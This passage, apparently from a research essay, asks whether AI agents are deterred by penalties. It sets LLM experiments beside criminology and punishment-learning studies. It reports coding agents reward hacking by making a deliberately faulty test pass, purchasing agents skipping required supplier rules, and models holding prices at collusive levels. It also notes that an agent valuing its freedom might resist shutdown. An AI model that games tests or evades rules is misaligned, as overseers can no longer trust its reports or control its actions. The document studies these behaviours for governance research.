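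On single questions, accuracy rose by as much as 36 points and fell by as much as 35. Much of this variation could be chance. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 runs has a standard error of about 14 points. Among a hundred such questions, the largest gain would be about 35 points even if the prompts had no effect. Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which prompt would help on which question.

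These results do not show that models ignore threats, because a wrong answer on an accuracy test, such as a chemistry question, is not a choice that a threat could deter. In Becker's terms, it brings the model no gain that a penalty could outweigh. At best, a threat could make the model work harder, for instance by reasoning for longer, and that only helps if the model is able to find the answer. The threats were also hard to believe, since a user cannot carry out a threat to punch a language model.

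A test of deterrence needs an act that the agent can choose and would otherwise find worthwhile, such as buying the cheap toner. Okamoto and colleagues' experiment included such an act and produced large changes in behavior.

### When another office pays the fine

Okamoto et al. also tested general deterrence by adding a casual remark about another office to the colleague's request. In one version, the colleague mentioned that an audit had just caught the company's Austin office using an uncertified supplier for a similar order, that the office had to pay the full $4,800 fine, and that the legal department wanted people to keep this in mind. In another version, the colleague said the Austin office had bought from an uncertified supplier, had not been audited, and had saved about $2,400.

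The table gives the share of runs that complied under the neutral wording, first when the prompt mentioned no fine of its own, then when it mentioned the small, unlikely one:

| Model | No fine: no remark | Austin fined | Austin escaped | Small fine: no remark | Austin fined | Austin escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 52% |
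| Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 100% | 58% | 68% | 79% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 92% | 75% | 38% | 100% | 28% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 81% | 100% | 45% | 50% | 100% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 77% | 96% | 73% | 64% | 88% | 43% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 96% | 58% | 80% | 72% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71% | 100% | 58% | 20% | 79% | 4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 60% | 100% | 8% | 8% | 92% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 100% | 40% | 12% | 80% | 16% |
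| Gemma 4 31B | 32% | 88% | 12% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 17% | 26% | 0% | 16% | 24% | 4% |

A remark about the fine reversed most of the drop in compliance that the small fine had caused. Average compliance with the small fine rose from 45% to 80%, and Grok's rose from 8% to 92%. The models that had complied least without the remark often gained the most, but GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model overall, barely changed.

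News of Austin's escape lowered average compliance to 30%. Okamoto and colleagues found a statistically reliable drop only in Nemotron and Grok, partly because several models already complied so rarely under the small fine that their compliance had little room to fall.

A revised estimate of the risk doesn't fully explain these gains. A $2,400 fine would only cancel out the saving, even if an audit were certain. If the model expects Austin's $4,800 fine instead, complying saves money only when the chance of an audit is above 0.5. If it treats "unlikely" as if it had seen one detected violation in five, Austin's case raises its estimate to two in six, or 0.33, and it should still buy the cheap toner. Only a model that held its starting estimate much less firmly would switch after one case.

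The models may have responded to the legal department's interest instead, since asking staff to keep a fine in mind is close to telling them to comply. This explanation is supported by a third version of the remark, in which the Austin office had used a certified supplier, an auditor had found nothing wrong with the purchase, and the legal department was happy. Nobody had paid a fine, but average compliance under the small fine still rose to 71%, nearly as much as when Austin had been fined. In GLM it rose from 16% to 62%, far more than after news of a fine. This remark also shows that audits happen, so it doesn't rule out deterrence. But a good example and the legal department's approval seem to account for much of the effect.

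### Coding teams that see a cheat punished

The remark about Austin didn't teach Penny how to break the rule, because any model can pick the cheaper supplier. In many other cases, an agent that learns of a punishment also learns how to commit the offense. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied such a case in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The offense was reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded.

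Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade the agent to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told it to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Honest agents either submitted correct code that failed the test or reported the problem with it. An agent cheated if its program passed that test, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that input.

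In most experiments, the agent could also open a file with its teammates' earlier programs, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Vaid then changed what the file contained. Unless noted otherwise, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The results below come from several experiments:

| What the agent could read | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 6% |
| No teammates' work, but a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
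| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, followed by a line about an audit and a penalty | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and, in nearly every case, rejected | 34% |

The line in the fourth row read "this acceptance was reversed after an audit, and K2 was penalized", where K2 was the teammate who had cheated. Without this line, 96% of agents in the same experiment cheated, compared with 44% when no teammate had cheated. The line therefore undid roughly half of the effect of the teammate's example.

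It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the penalty. The line included both the fact that the acceptance no longer stood and the fact that K2 was penalized, and Vaid had no condition with only one of them. It also left out the size of the penalty and whether the reader's own work would be audited. An agent could reasonably conclude that cheating gets past the automatic check and that audits come later, if at all.

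The AI reviewer read each program before labeling it and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. An agent that saw a record of one of these reviews had good reason to expect the reviewer to reject its own cheat too. Still, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one cheated. That is about a third as many as after an accepted cheat, but several times as many as when agents worked alone.

Seeing honest work penalized with low scores also led some agents to cheat. In one experiment, each agent saw six teammates whose correct programs had failed the faulty test. None of these teammates had cheated, but 14% of the agents did, compared with none of those that saw an empty file.

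### Differences between models

Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, and so did two small open models. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 44% of runs when no teammate had cheated and in 96% after one accepted cheat. The same example took GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra from 17% to 58%. With three accepted cheats in the file, the rates were 100%, 94% and 68%, respectively.

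Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, so it evidently noticed the opportunity. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and notes that another group found Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

### Warnings and carry-over

Honest teammates could reduce cheating by posting a warning in the team's chat. The warnings named the faulty test and the rule but did not threaten a penalty. When the record showed a cheat without a label, one warning cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment without labels, one cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

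Once the file showed the cheat as accepted, timing mattered more than repetition. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A note that an honest agent placed in the file above its own code had almost no effect, as 78 of 84 agents cheated with the note and 81 without it.

Vaid also tested whether agents kept cheating when they moved to a new problem with an empty file. When the conversation continued, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the shares were 39% and 32%, so the example mostly influenced agents that still had it in their context.

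In a larger experiment, Vaid connected agents in networks of 256. Each agent saw the programs of six neighbors, without labels, and one agent in each network cheated from the start. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated in 44% of cases and the others in 2%. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not always carry over. Vaid did not test whether seeing a punished cheater makes agents more honest on later problems.

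### Permission or a method

Vaid considers two reasons why agents copy a cheat. The accepted label may act as permission, because it shows what the people or programs in charge will tolerate. Or the record may show agents how to pass the faulty test, which every correct program fails but the teammate's program passes.

The evidence for permission is that agents were far more likely to copy the same cheat when it was labelled as accepted than when it was labelled as rejected, had its acceptance withdrawn or had no label. Telling agents that passing code is accepted raised cheating from 6% to 44% before they had seen any cheat, so many of them already knew how to cheat. Agents also often cited the earlier acceptance in their written reasoning.

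Vaid also trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a network's internal activity, to recognize when a prompt had told one model, Llama-3.1-8B, that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), the model scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. The cheat raised the score in both cases, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence that the label had an effect.

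Okamoto and colleagues found that permission can override a fine. In one condition, a procurement director had authorized Penny to use any supplier and promised to deal with questions about compliance. Grok, Gemini and Gemma then never chose a certified supplier, even when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely. The director's note did not reduce the fine the company would have to pay.

Most agents copied a cheat labeled as rejected, and a third cheated after a reviewer had turned down nearly every cheat. Permission cannot explain either result. Agents may instead have learned how to cheat from the examples, since a rejected program still shows how to pass the test. Language models are also more likely to repeat their own failed attempts after seeing them, even when those attempts have low scores. Vaid found that agents were even more likely to copy a teammate than themselves, with all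 84 copying an accepted cheat attributed to a teammate and 72 of 84 copying one that appeared as their own earlier attempt.

But the method alone can't explain the cheating either. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat as an anonymous piece of code, only 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 without it. Every agent that cheated in that experiment wrote its own code instead of copying the example. The demonstration probably increases cheating most when the agent also has a reason to think cheating is acceptable.

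The two kinds of task also differ in what an honest agent has to give up. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, the company still gets its toner if Penny complies. News of a fine had to outweigh only $2,400 and a few days' delay, so a small push toward compliance can be enough. In Vaid's experiment, an honest programming agent has to submit work that fails or abandon the task. The line about the audit therefore had to outweigh the agent's entire success, and the same file showed the agent how to succeed dishonestly.

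## How people learn from punishment they have received

The agents in the toner and coding experiments read about penalties that others had received. People learn about punishment that way too, but they also learn from their own fines and arrests, and from the times they got away with something. Stafford and Warr based their theory on all these kinds of experience. A driver with one speeding ticket has probably also sped on hundreds of trips without getting one, and has some friends who have had tickets and others who never have. Each of these experiences can change the driver's estimate of the risk. The older division into specific and general deterrence left out the experience of avoiding punishment.

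This makes deterrence harder to test. A survey would have to ask people what offenses they and their friends have committed, which ones were punished, and how likely and how severe they expect punishment to be. Mears and Stafford (2026), in *Deterrence*, go further and argue that a given sanction has no single deterrent effect, because every punishment affects people with different histories of being punished and escaping punishment. They also think researchers know little about the conditions under which legal sanctions deter crime, despite a very large literature.

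### How much an arrest changes the estimate

An arrest deters someone only if it raises their estimate of the risk of getting caught and the higher estimate then leads them to offend less. Some of the best evidence on both steps comes from Pathways to Desistance, a study that followed 1,354 young offenders from Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years after their convictions, mostly for felonies. They were 16 on average when they joined. Researchers interviewed them every six months for three years and then once a year about their crimes, their arrests and how likely they thought they were to get caught.

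Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, used these interviews to fit a model in which people apply Bayes' rule to revise their estimates of the chance of getting caught. The new evidence in each period is the number of arrests divided by the number of crimes the person reports. In the fitted model, being arrested after committing one crime raises the estimate by 6.3 percent, compared with escaping arrest. Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015), in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, a government bulletin on the same project, put the average increase from an arrest at about 5 percent divided by the number of crimes, so one arrest in ten crimes raises the estimate by only about half a percent. Young people whose crimes went undetected lowered their estimates.

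The purchasing agent with the Beta(1, 9) prior learned slightly faster than the young offenders. After one violation, its estimate was 0.18 if the auditor detected it and 0.09 if not, a gap of 9 percentage points. If the 6.3 percent is also in percentage points, the young offenders behaved on average like an agent whose prior was worth about 15 past violations instead of 10. If it is a proportion of their earlier estimate, their estimates changed even less.

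Anwar and Loughran also found that experienced offenders responded less to an arrest than beginners did, as Bayes' rule predicts. Someone with a long record of crimes and arrests already has a firm estimate of the odds of being caught, so one more arrest changes that estimate little. An arrest early in a criminal career may therefore deter more than a later one.

An arrest for an aggressive crime also raised the perceived risk of arrest for theft and similar crimes, though perhaps by slightly less. The bulletin describes this research as showing that an arrest affects the perceived risk only for that type of crime, a stronger claim than Anwar and Loughran's own conclusion.

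These averages combine recent arrests with ones from many months before the interview. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026) separates them, using the Pathways data and a survey of young people in Denver. People with a recent arrest raised their estimates by a relatively large amount. Among those arrested earlier in the period covered by the interview, the effect was small and could have been chance. People seem to return toward their earlier beliefs over time. By contrast, the record of a deduction in an agent's context stays the same until someone clears the context.

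### From a higher estimate to fewer crimes

In the Pathways study, young people who thought they were more likely to get caught committed fewer crimes, but only when they put the risk above about 30%. Between 30% and 90%, offending fell steadily as the estimate rose, and above 90% it fell much faster. If an arrest raises a young offender's estimate from 10% to 16%, the offender has learned something, but the new estimate is still too low to affect offending.

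Loughran and colleagues suggest that people who perceive a risk below 30% do not find the threat credible. But an offender who weighs the risk of punishment against the gain from a crime would also have a threshold, like the purchasing agent's 0.2, so these young people may have considered the risk and still judged the crime worthwhile.

For crimes that bring in money, perceived risk deterred young people more when they were unsure what the risk was, at least if their estimates were low. Loughran and colleagues therefore argue for unpredictable police patrols, which could deter more crime with the same number of officers.

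Young people whom the courts sent to an institution reoffended about as much as young people with similar backgrounds who were put on probation. Before matching for background, the institution group averaged 1.2 new arrests a year and the probation group 0.63, because courts send riskier offenders to institutions. Longer stays did not reduce offending either.

### Certainty and severity

In *Deterrence*, which builds on his 2013 review, Nagin similarly concludes that, for punishment in general, the certainty of getting caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Part of his evidence comes from the age at which offenders move from juvenile to adult courts, where penalties are much harsher. In Florida, offending did not noticeably drop at that age, which is 18. In a national survey, young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose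 by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age of majority in their state, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

The severity of punishment has some effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a comparable group with one. Nagin adds that the cost of those sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. In a randomized trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, the threat of a short jail term worked very well, and that threat was immediate and almost certain to be carried out. Nagin concludes that a short sentence can deter people who would otherwise face none, but that adding years to a long sentence has little or no deterrent effect.

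Becker's model explains this pattern only if offenders like risk. Nagin instead attributes it to the consequences of the arrest itself, such as losing a job or the respect of friends and family, which depend little on the sentence. People also cannot respond to a sentence they have never heard of. Apel, in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, concludes that people have an imperfect idea of the punishments the law allows but do notice changes in enforcement.

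Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review written for a US defense project, ranks the certainty of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity. He stresses that even certainty usually has a weak effect. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use.

Mears and Stafford question whether certainty, severity and speed can be ranked separately, since every punishment has some degree of all three. A study of longer sentences measures their effect at the local detection rate. Where the police catch few offenders, a longer sentence may have little of the effect it would have elsewhere. The trial with unpaid fines fits this view, because it combined a modest penalty with near certainty of receiving it.

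### People who keep choosing the punished action

In these field studies, researchers ask people how likely they are to get caught. Such studies cannot easily show whether someone has connected a punishment with the act that led to it, because an arrest usually makes the reason clear. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (2021), Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues studied this with a computer game in which players had to work out for themselves what they were being punished for. They based the game on their earlier experiments with rats.

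In the game, 135 psychology students earned points by clicking on two planets. Every click had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. After six minutes, the researchers added a penalty. A click on one planet now had a 20% chance of bringing a pirate ship, which took 20% of the player's points six seconds later. Clicks on the other planet brought a harmless ship equally often. Clicks on both planets still earned points at the same rate, so the best strategy was to click only on the safe one.

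After nine minutes with the penalty, 43 players had learned to avoid the punished planet. The other 92 (68%) still clicked on both planets about equally and made no significant gain in points. They disliked losing points as much as the others did, clicked as often, and knew which ship took their points, but most had not worked out which planet that ship came from. Players' beliefs about what caused the attacks were enough to place 84.7% of them in the right group. Questionnaires on impulsivity, anxiety and personality did not distinguish the two groups.

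The mistaken players reasoned consistently. Their estimates of how often each planet led to an attack closely matched their beliefs about the ships. A player who thinks both planets lead to attacks equally often has no reason to prefer either one.

### What happens when people are told

In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to correct players' false beliefs about what caused the penalty. After nine minutes with the penalty, players were shown which planet had been attracting the pirates. They had to pass a short test on this before they could play one more round. In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with people from 24 countries, who could win a bonus for a high score.

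| Study | Players | Avoided the planet after experience alone | Avoided it only after being told | Largely kept clicking on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, three experiments | 404 | 104 (26%) | 191 (47%) | 109 (27%) |
| 2025 | 267 | 70 (26%) | 126 (47%) | 71 (27%) |

In both studies, about 64% of the players who had not learned from experience changed their behavior when they were told. But that share depends on how the researchers set up the penalty and on who stayed in the sample. The 2023 experiments excluded almost half of their 775 students, mostly for not paying attention.

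The frequency of a penalty mattered more than its size. In one of the 2023 experiments, some players faced a 10% chance of a ship that took 40% of their points, and others a 40% chance of a ship that took 10%. The expected loss was 4% of the player's points per click in both groups, but more people learned to avoid the planet when the penalty was frequent and mild. Zeng and colleagues found the same. A player who often loses points soon after clicking on a planet has more chances to notice the connection. Part of the advantage of certainty over severity may therefore come from people learning which action is punished, before they weigh the odds.

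Rare penalties also made the explanation less effective, though it was just as accurate. A false belief formed while penalties are rare is harder to correct later, which the researchers call a punishment trap. Some players may also have had less reason to doubt their strategy. Among those with a 20% chance of a ship, players who later ignored the explanation had gained an average of 272 points in the round before it, while those who followed it had lost 315. But this difference explained only about 5% of the variation in who ignored it.

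The researchers call the last group "compulsive", though they use the word only to describe the behavior. These players reduced their clicks on the punished planet a little. Some still blamed the safe planet, although they had passed the test. Others corrected their beliefs but did not change their strategy to match.

Zeng and colleagues retested 128 of their players six months later. Most fell into the same group as before, but players' first results only moderately predicted their second, so the differences between players are partly stable.

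### Habit and expectation

People who continue to choose a punished action may be acting out of habit, meaning that a familiar situation triggers the action without any thought of the result. Work by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine separates habits from actions guided by an expected result, using a test called outcome devaluation. Researchers first train an animal to do something for a reward. Next, they change what the reward is worth to the animal, without letting it practice the action. They then let it act again but withhold the reward, so it cannot learn from the result. If its behavior has changed, it must have been acting on an expectation of the reward and what that reward is now worth.

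In a 1981 experiment, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate the pellets. When the lever returned, the rats pressed it less, although pressing it had never made them ill. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing, which suggests that the action had become a habit.

The same test would work for a penalty. In the planets game, researchers could announce that points lost to pirates no longer count. Players who avoided the punished planet because they expected to lose points would go back to clicking on both planets, since both still earn points, while players who avoided it out of habit would stay with the safe one. Telling players where the pirates come from is different, because it changes what they believe causes the loss without changing how much the loss counts.

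Behavior that continues after devaluation is not always a habit. A driver may still keep to the speed limit after a city abolishes speeding fines because they think speeding is wrong.

Instead of using devaluation, Zeng and colleagues looked for habits by asking players after each round how they had divided their clicks between the planets and how they should have divided them to earn the most. In all three groups, both answers closely matched what the players had done, so the researchers concluded that even the compulsive players were acting deliberately. This evidence is indirect, since people may call a strategy the best simply because they have been using it. But the game lasted only 18 minutes, so players had little time to form a habit.

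### Learning without anticipating, and the reverse

The players who learned only when told disliked the pirate ship and knew that an attack would follow, but they had not learned that their own clicks led to it. They also did not always act on what they knew. In the 2021 experiment, players could sometimes give up 50 points for a shield against an approaching ship, and those who had not learned to avoid the punished planet used it against harmless ships almost as readily as against pirates.

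Other people learn about a punishment but do not change their behavior. Some of the compulsive players knew which planet to avoid and still clicked on it. The young men who reached the age of majority expected jail to be more likely but did not clearly commit fewer crimes.

For nearly half of the players, one screen of text did what nine minutes of losses had not, without further punishment. Publicity can have a similar effect outside the laboratory, but experience can undo it. Tyler describes a publicized crackdown that reduced drunk driving at first. Over time, the public realized that the risk of getting caught was still low, and drunk driving returned to its earlier level.

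## Whether learning from penalties in context is responsiveness to threat

Drivers who stay sober during a police crackdown, and drink again once they think the risk of getting caught is low, are responding to a threat. The purchasing agent that asks for approval after losing 10 points may be doing the same, or it may only be reacting to the loss. The difference matters to anyone who plans to govern AI agents with penalties, because penalties can prevent a first violation only if the agent responds to the threat of them. Legal scholars disagree about whether AI agents respond to sanctions at all, and philosophers who study threats set a stricter standard than either side.

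### A sanction that reaches the agent's goals

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) take a functional view. They argue that a legal penalty changes the costs and benefits of an agent's options, and that an agent that pursues goals will change its conduct in response, whatever its inner life is like. They do not claim that AI agents are conscious. They note that even the bacterium *E. coli* changes its path as the nutrients and toxins around it change.

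On their account, a legal penalty works only if it hinders the agent's goals and the agent learns of it while operating. They distinguish this response to penalties from the responses that training builds into a model's weights, and they expect it even from an agent that has never trained on legal penalties.

The purchasing agent meets both conditions on order 4, because its goal is to earn points and it learned from its context that the deduction had taken away 10. But Arbel and colleagues also expect competent agents to refrain from harmful acts that the law punishes, and an agent can only refrain if it considers the punishment beforehand. A bacterium that swims away from a toxin has already been exposed to it. Likewise, an agent can meet both conditions by learning from its own penalties and still commit the first violation that the law was meant to prevent.

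A penalty also has to reach the agent that misbehaved. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where people blame Anna whenever either one misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. The same problem arises if one instance of the purchasing agent skips an approval and the deduction goes into another instance's context. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a related loophole, in which a developer whose model has a bad record could change the model's weights slightly and release it as a new model with a clean record.

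In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) finds it unclear how fines or prison could deter AI agents. These penalties work on people because people want money and freedom, which AI agents do not value by default. He cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and that a penalty can deter a robot only if its algorithm includes the penalty's cost. Kolt thinks making agents care about money or freedom could backfire, because an agent that cares about its own money has a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and one that cares about its freedom has a reason to resist being shut down.

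Kolt adds that harm from AI agents often comes from incompetence rather than disloyalty. A customer service agent may misstate a company's policy because the question is unfamiliar. The agent gains nothing from the mistake, so a threat has nothing to deter. But a recorded penalty might still show it that the answer was wrong, so an agent can learn from a penalty even when deterrence is impossible.

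Kolt agrees with Arbel and colleagues that a penalty must affect something the agent pursues, but they disagree about whether it usually does. The toner experiment by Okamoto and colleagues supplies some evidence on this question. Penny, the purchasing assistant, had no money of its own, and the company would have paid any fine. The models still complied more often on average as the stated fine and the chance of an audit rose. Penny had been instructed to watch costs, and that was enough for the fine to affect something it pursued.

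Kolt's doubt is stronger for penalties unrelated to the agent's task, such as imprisonment. He notes that corporations raise a similar problem. Arbel and colleagues propose to solve it for AI agents by giving them a kind of corporation to run, which would own money and computing power. The agents would need these resources whatever their goals, so a fine on the corporation would set them back.

### A threat as a conditional claim

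Neither side defines a threat. Philosophers have mostly analyzed threats as part of coercion, and many start from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version of his conditions. Applied to the purchasing agent, the company coerces the agent into not skipping approvals if and only if:

- the company aims to keep the agent from skipping approvals;
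- the company communicates a claim to the agent;
- the claim indicates that if the agent skips an approval, the company will bring about a consequence that makes skipping less desirable to the agent than not skipping;
- the agent finds the claim credible;
- the agent does not skip approvals;
- part of the agent's reason for not skipping them is to make that consequence less likely.

The line "order 3, approval missing, 10 points deducted" reports something that has already happened. It works as a threat only if the agent infers that the company will deduct points again. Gibbs's definition of deterrence is looser, because it covers a perceived risk of punishment that nobody has announced. Neither definition requires the threat to be real, so a company without an auditor can deter an agent that believes there is one. But under both, the agent must hold back partly because of the risk of punishment.

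The hidden obstacles in the grid experiments do not meet Nozick's conditions. An agent learns to go around an obstacle after hitting it, but an obstacle cannot tell the agent what will happen next time. On the functional view, the agent's response to the penalty is enough to count as responsiveness to threat.

Before Nozick, political philosophers generally counted both direct force and threats of force as coercion. Nozick left direct force out because it does not work through the will of the person coerced, and some later writers have put it back in. Idowu and colleagues translate human sanctions into measures for AI agents, and they include both kinds. One of their sanctions lowers an agent's reward, and another takes away its tools or communication channels. If the company removes the agent's ability to place an order without approval, the violations will stop, but the agent is not refraining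 from anything. A warning that it will lose that ability could be a threat.

Philosophers also dispute Nozick's condition that a threat must succeed to count as coercion. Critics point out that whether a threat succeeds may depend only on the target's mood. When testing an agent, it is simpler to ask separately whether an announcement is a threat and whether the agent is responsive to it. An announcement can be a threat even if the agent ignores it.

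The condition about the agent's reason is the hardest to check in a machine. The practical approach is to vary only the prospect of a penalty and see whether the behavior changes.

### Five tests

Penalties and compliance can go together without deterrence, as Williams and Hawkins explain. Where people strongly condemn crime, that condemnation may lead the police to make more arrests and residents to commit fewer crimes. Similarly, a company that cares a lot about approvals may audit them often and also instruct its agents firmly, and the instructions may cause the compliance. Each test below therefore changes only the prospect of a penalty, and every version of the prompt states that approval is required.

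Three simplified agents give different predictions. The gradient-shaped agent is the one-weight agent after enough training to make it comply. The in-context learner is the agent with the Beta(1, 9) prior, and it learns only from recorded results. The deterred agent works out the expected penalty from everything it has read and acts on that estimate.

One test is whether the agent complies before any penalty has fallen. Some agents read that an auditor checks three orders in ten and deducts 10 points for a missing approval, while others read nothing about audits. The deterred agent complies on order 1 if it has read the announcement, because the expected penalty of 3 points exceeds the net gain of 2 from skipping the approval. The in-context learner skips the approval either way. The gradient-shaped agent complies either way, so its compliance does not come from the announcement. Many language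 models pass this test in one respect, since the stated fine changed Penny's choice before anyone had paid one. But an obedient agent that takes any mention of a penalty as extra emphasis on the rule would also pass.

**Does it follow the stated probability and size?** The announcement can vary these separately:

| Stated chance of detection | Stated penalty | Expected penalty | Deterred agent |
|---|---|---|---|
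| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | Violates |
| 0.1 | 30 | 3 | Complies |
| 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | Violates |
| 0.3 | 10 | 3 | Complies |

An obedient agent complies in all four cases. One that responds only to a high chance of detection complies in the last two. This is closer to what Tyler reports about people, for whom perceived certainty matters most. Okamoto and colleagues raised the chance of an audit and the fine together, so their results cannot distinguish these patterns. Another useful check is to multiply every gain and penalty by ten. This leaves the best choice unchanged, so an agent that complies more often is reacting to the size of the numbers.

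A test of whether agents respond to threat has to change the stated penalty figures while keeping the weights fixed. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues on pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action. The programs learned to collude by keeping prices high. Chica and colleagues then added a penalty to the learning rule whenever a program's price exceeded the market average. Larger penalties reduced collusion more, and a large enough penalty almost eliminated it. But the penalty affected the programs only through the learning rule, and nobody announced it to them. Agents deterred by an announced penalty could show the same relationship between penalty size and collusion.

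**Does the agent resume skipping approval when the sanction is credibly withdrawn?** After order 20, the company announces that the auditor has left. The deterred agent skips approval on the remaining 30 orders. The gradient-shaped agent and the in-context learner keep asking for approval because neither uses the announcement. The announcement should come from the same source as the original threat, so that the agent has equal reason to believe both. A person who keeps complying may have been deterred at first and later come to accept the rule.

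**Does the agent's behavior change when the penalty is refunded?** This time the auditor stays and records every violation it detects, but the company refunds the deducted points at the end of the day. Psychologists devalue a reward in a similar way to test whether an animal acts from habit. The chance of detection is the same, but being caught no longer lowers the agent's final score, so the deterred agent goes back to violating. An agent that took the deduction as a sign that the company wants approvals has no reason to change, because violations still lead to deductions.

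Language models often change course after much weaker signals than a fine, which is why this test is needed. In some of Okamoto and colleagues' runs, an employee replied to the recommendation by asking only "can you double-check that?" Models that had chosen a certified supplier kept their choice in 80% to 100% of cases, while those that had chosen an uncertified one frequently switched, although nobody had mentioned a new penalty. A model that complies after a deduction may therefore be responding to the objection rather than the penalty. The effect may differ when the objection comes from another AI agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats it as unknown whether such disapproval changes the later conduct of the agent that receives it.

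**Does the agent avoid acts that the announcement covers but nobody has punished?** Suppose the company announces a 10-point deduction for skipping an approval or paying a supplier from a personal account, but the auditor has so far caught only missing approvals. The deterred agent avoids both acts. An in-context learner has no recorded results for using a personal account, so it has learned nothing about it. Arbel and colleagues use a puppy to illustrate the same problem in training. After scoldings in the living room, it may learn not to urinate there but still urinate in the bedroom.

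A capable learner may extend a penalty to similar acts, as young offenders did when an arrest for one type of crime raised their estimate of the risk for others. The test should therefore include an act that resembles the punished one but that the announcement doesn't mention, such as splitting an order in two to stay below the approval limit. A learner that generalizes by similarity is more likely to avoid splitting orders than to avoid using a personal account, while a deterred agent that takes the announcement literally is more likely to avoid using a personal account.

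No single test is enough to show that an agent is responding to threat. An obedient agent complies before any penalty and avoids every act on the list, but it doesn't change its behavior in response to the odds of a penalty, the refund or the auditor's departure.

### High prices that nobody defends

Agents that comply for different reasons can behave identically until their situation changes. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) shows this in a simulated market where two firms repeatedly set prices at the same time. A firm that charges less than its rival wins customers. At the competitive price, neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. Both would earn more if they charged the monopoly price, but each would then be tempted to undercut the other. A cartel holds only if each firm deters the other from undercutting, by responding with price cuts that make it unprofitable.

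The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, with a version of the REINFORCE algorithm. Its opponent was a simple tit-for-tat program that copied the model's last price, so if the model cut its price, it earned more in that period and less afterwards. The model learned to charge the monopoly price when training credited each price with later profits as well as current ones, but when training counted only current profits, it undercut its rival until prices fell to the competitive level. So the model learned restraint because the training signal included the losses from retaliation.

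Tran and Yu then removed the tit-for-tat program and paired the trained model with a copy of itself. Both copies charged twice their cost, slightly above the monopoly price, and earned 1.50 times the competitive profit. From the prices and profits alone, this looks like a working cartel.

To find out whether either firm was enforcing it, they cloned the market partway through a run, including both agents' histories and all future random numbers. In the clone, they forced one firm to cut its price by 10% for a single period. If both firms charge 1.81, for example, the forced firm charges 1.63. If its rival then also charges 1.63 in the clone but stays at 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the whole cut, and its response is 1. A firm that only maximizes its current profit would follow about a third of such a cut. For a response to count as punishment, it must be clearly larger than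 that, and the cut must lose money for the firm that made it.

The method works only if the two markets would have stayed the same without the cut. For models the researchers ran themselves, clones without a forced cut agreed with the originals in 94% to 98% of calls. The method also detected agents known to punish. A larger model instructed to punish cuts responded by 1.72, and the cut lost money.

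The rival that had trained against tit-for-tat did not respond to the forced price cut. The cut earned the firm that made it 0.39 of one period's competitive profit, and the result was the same in all three training runs. Neither copy cut its price on its own, though each could have gained by doing so because the other would not have punished it.

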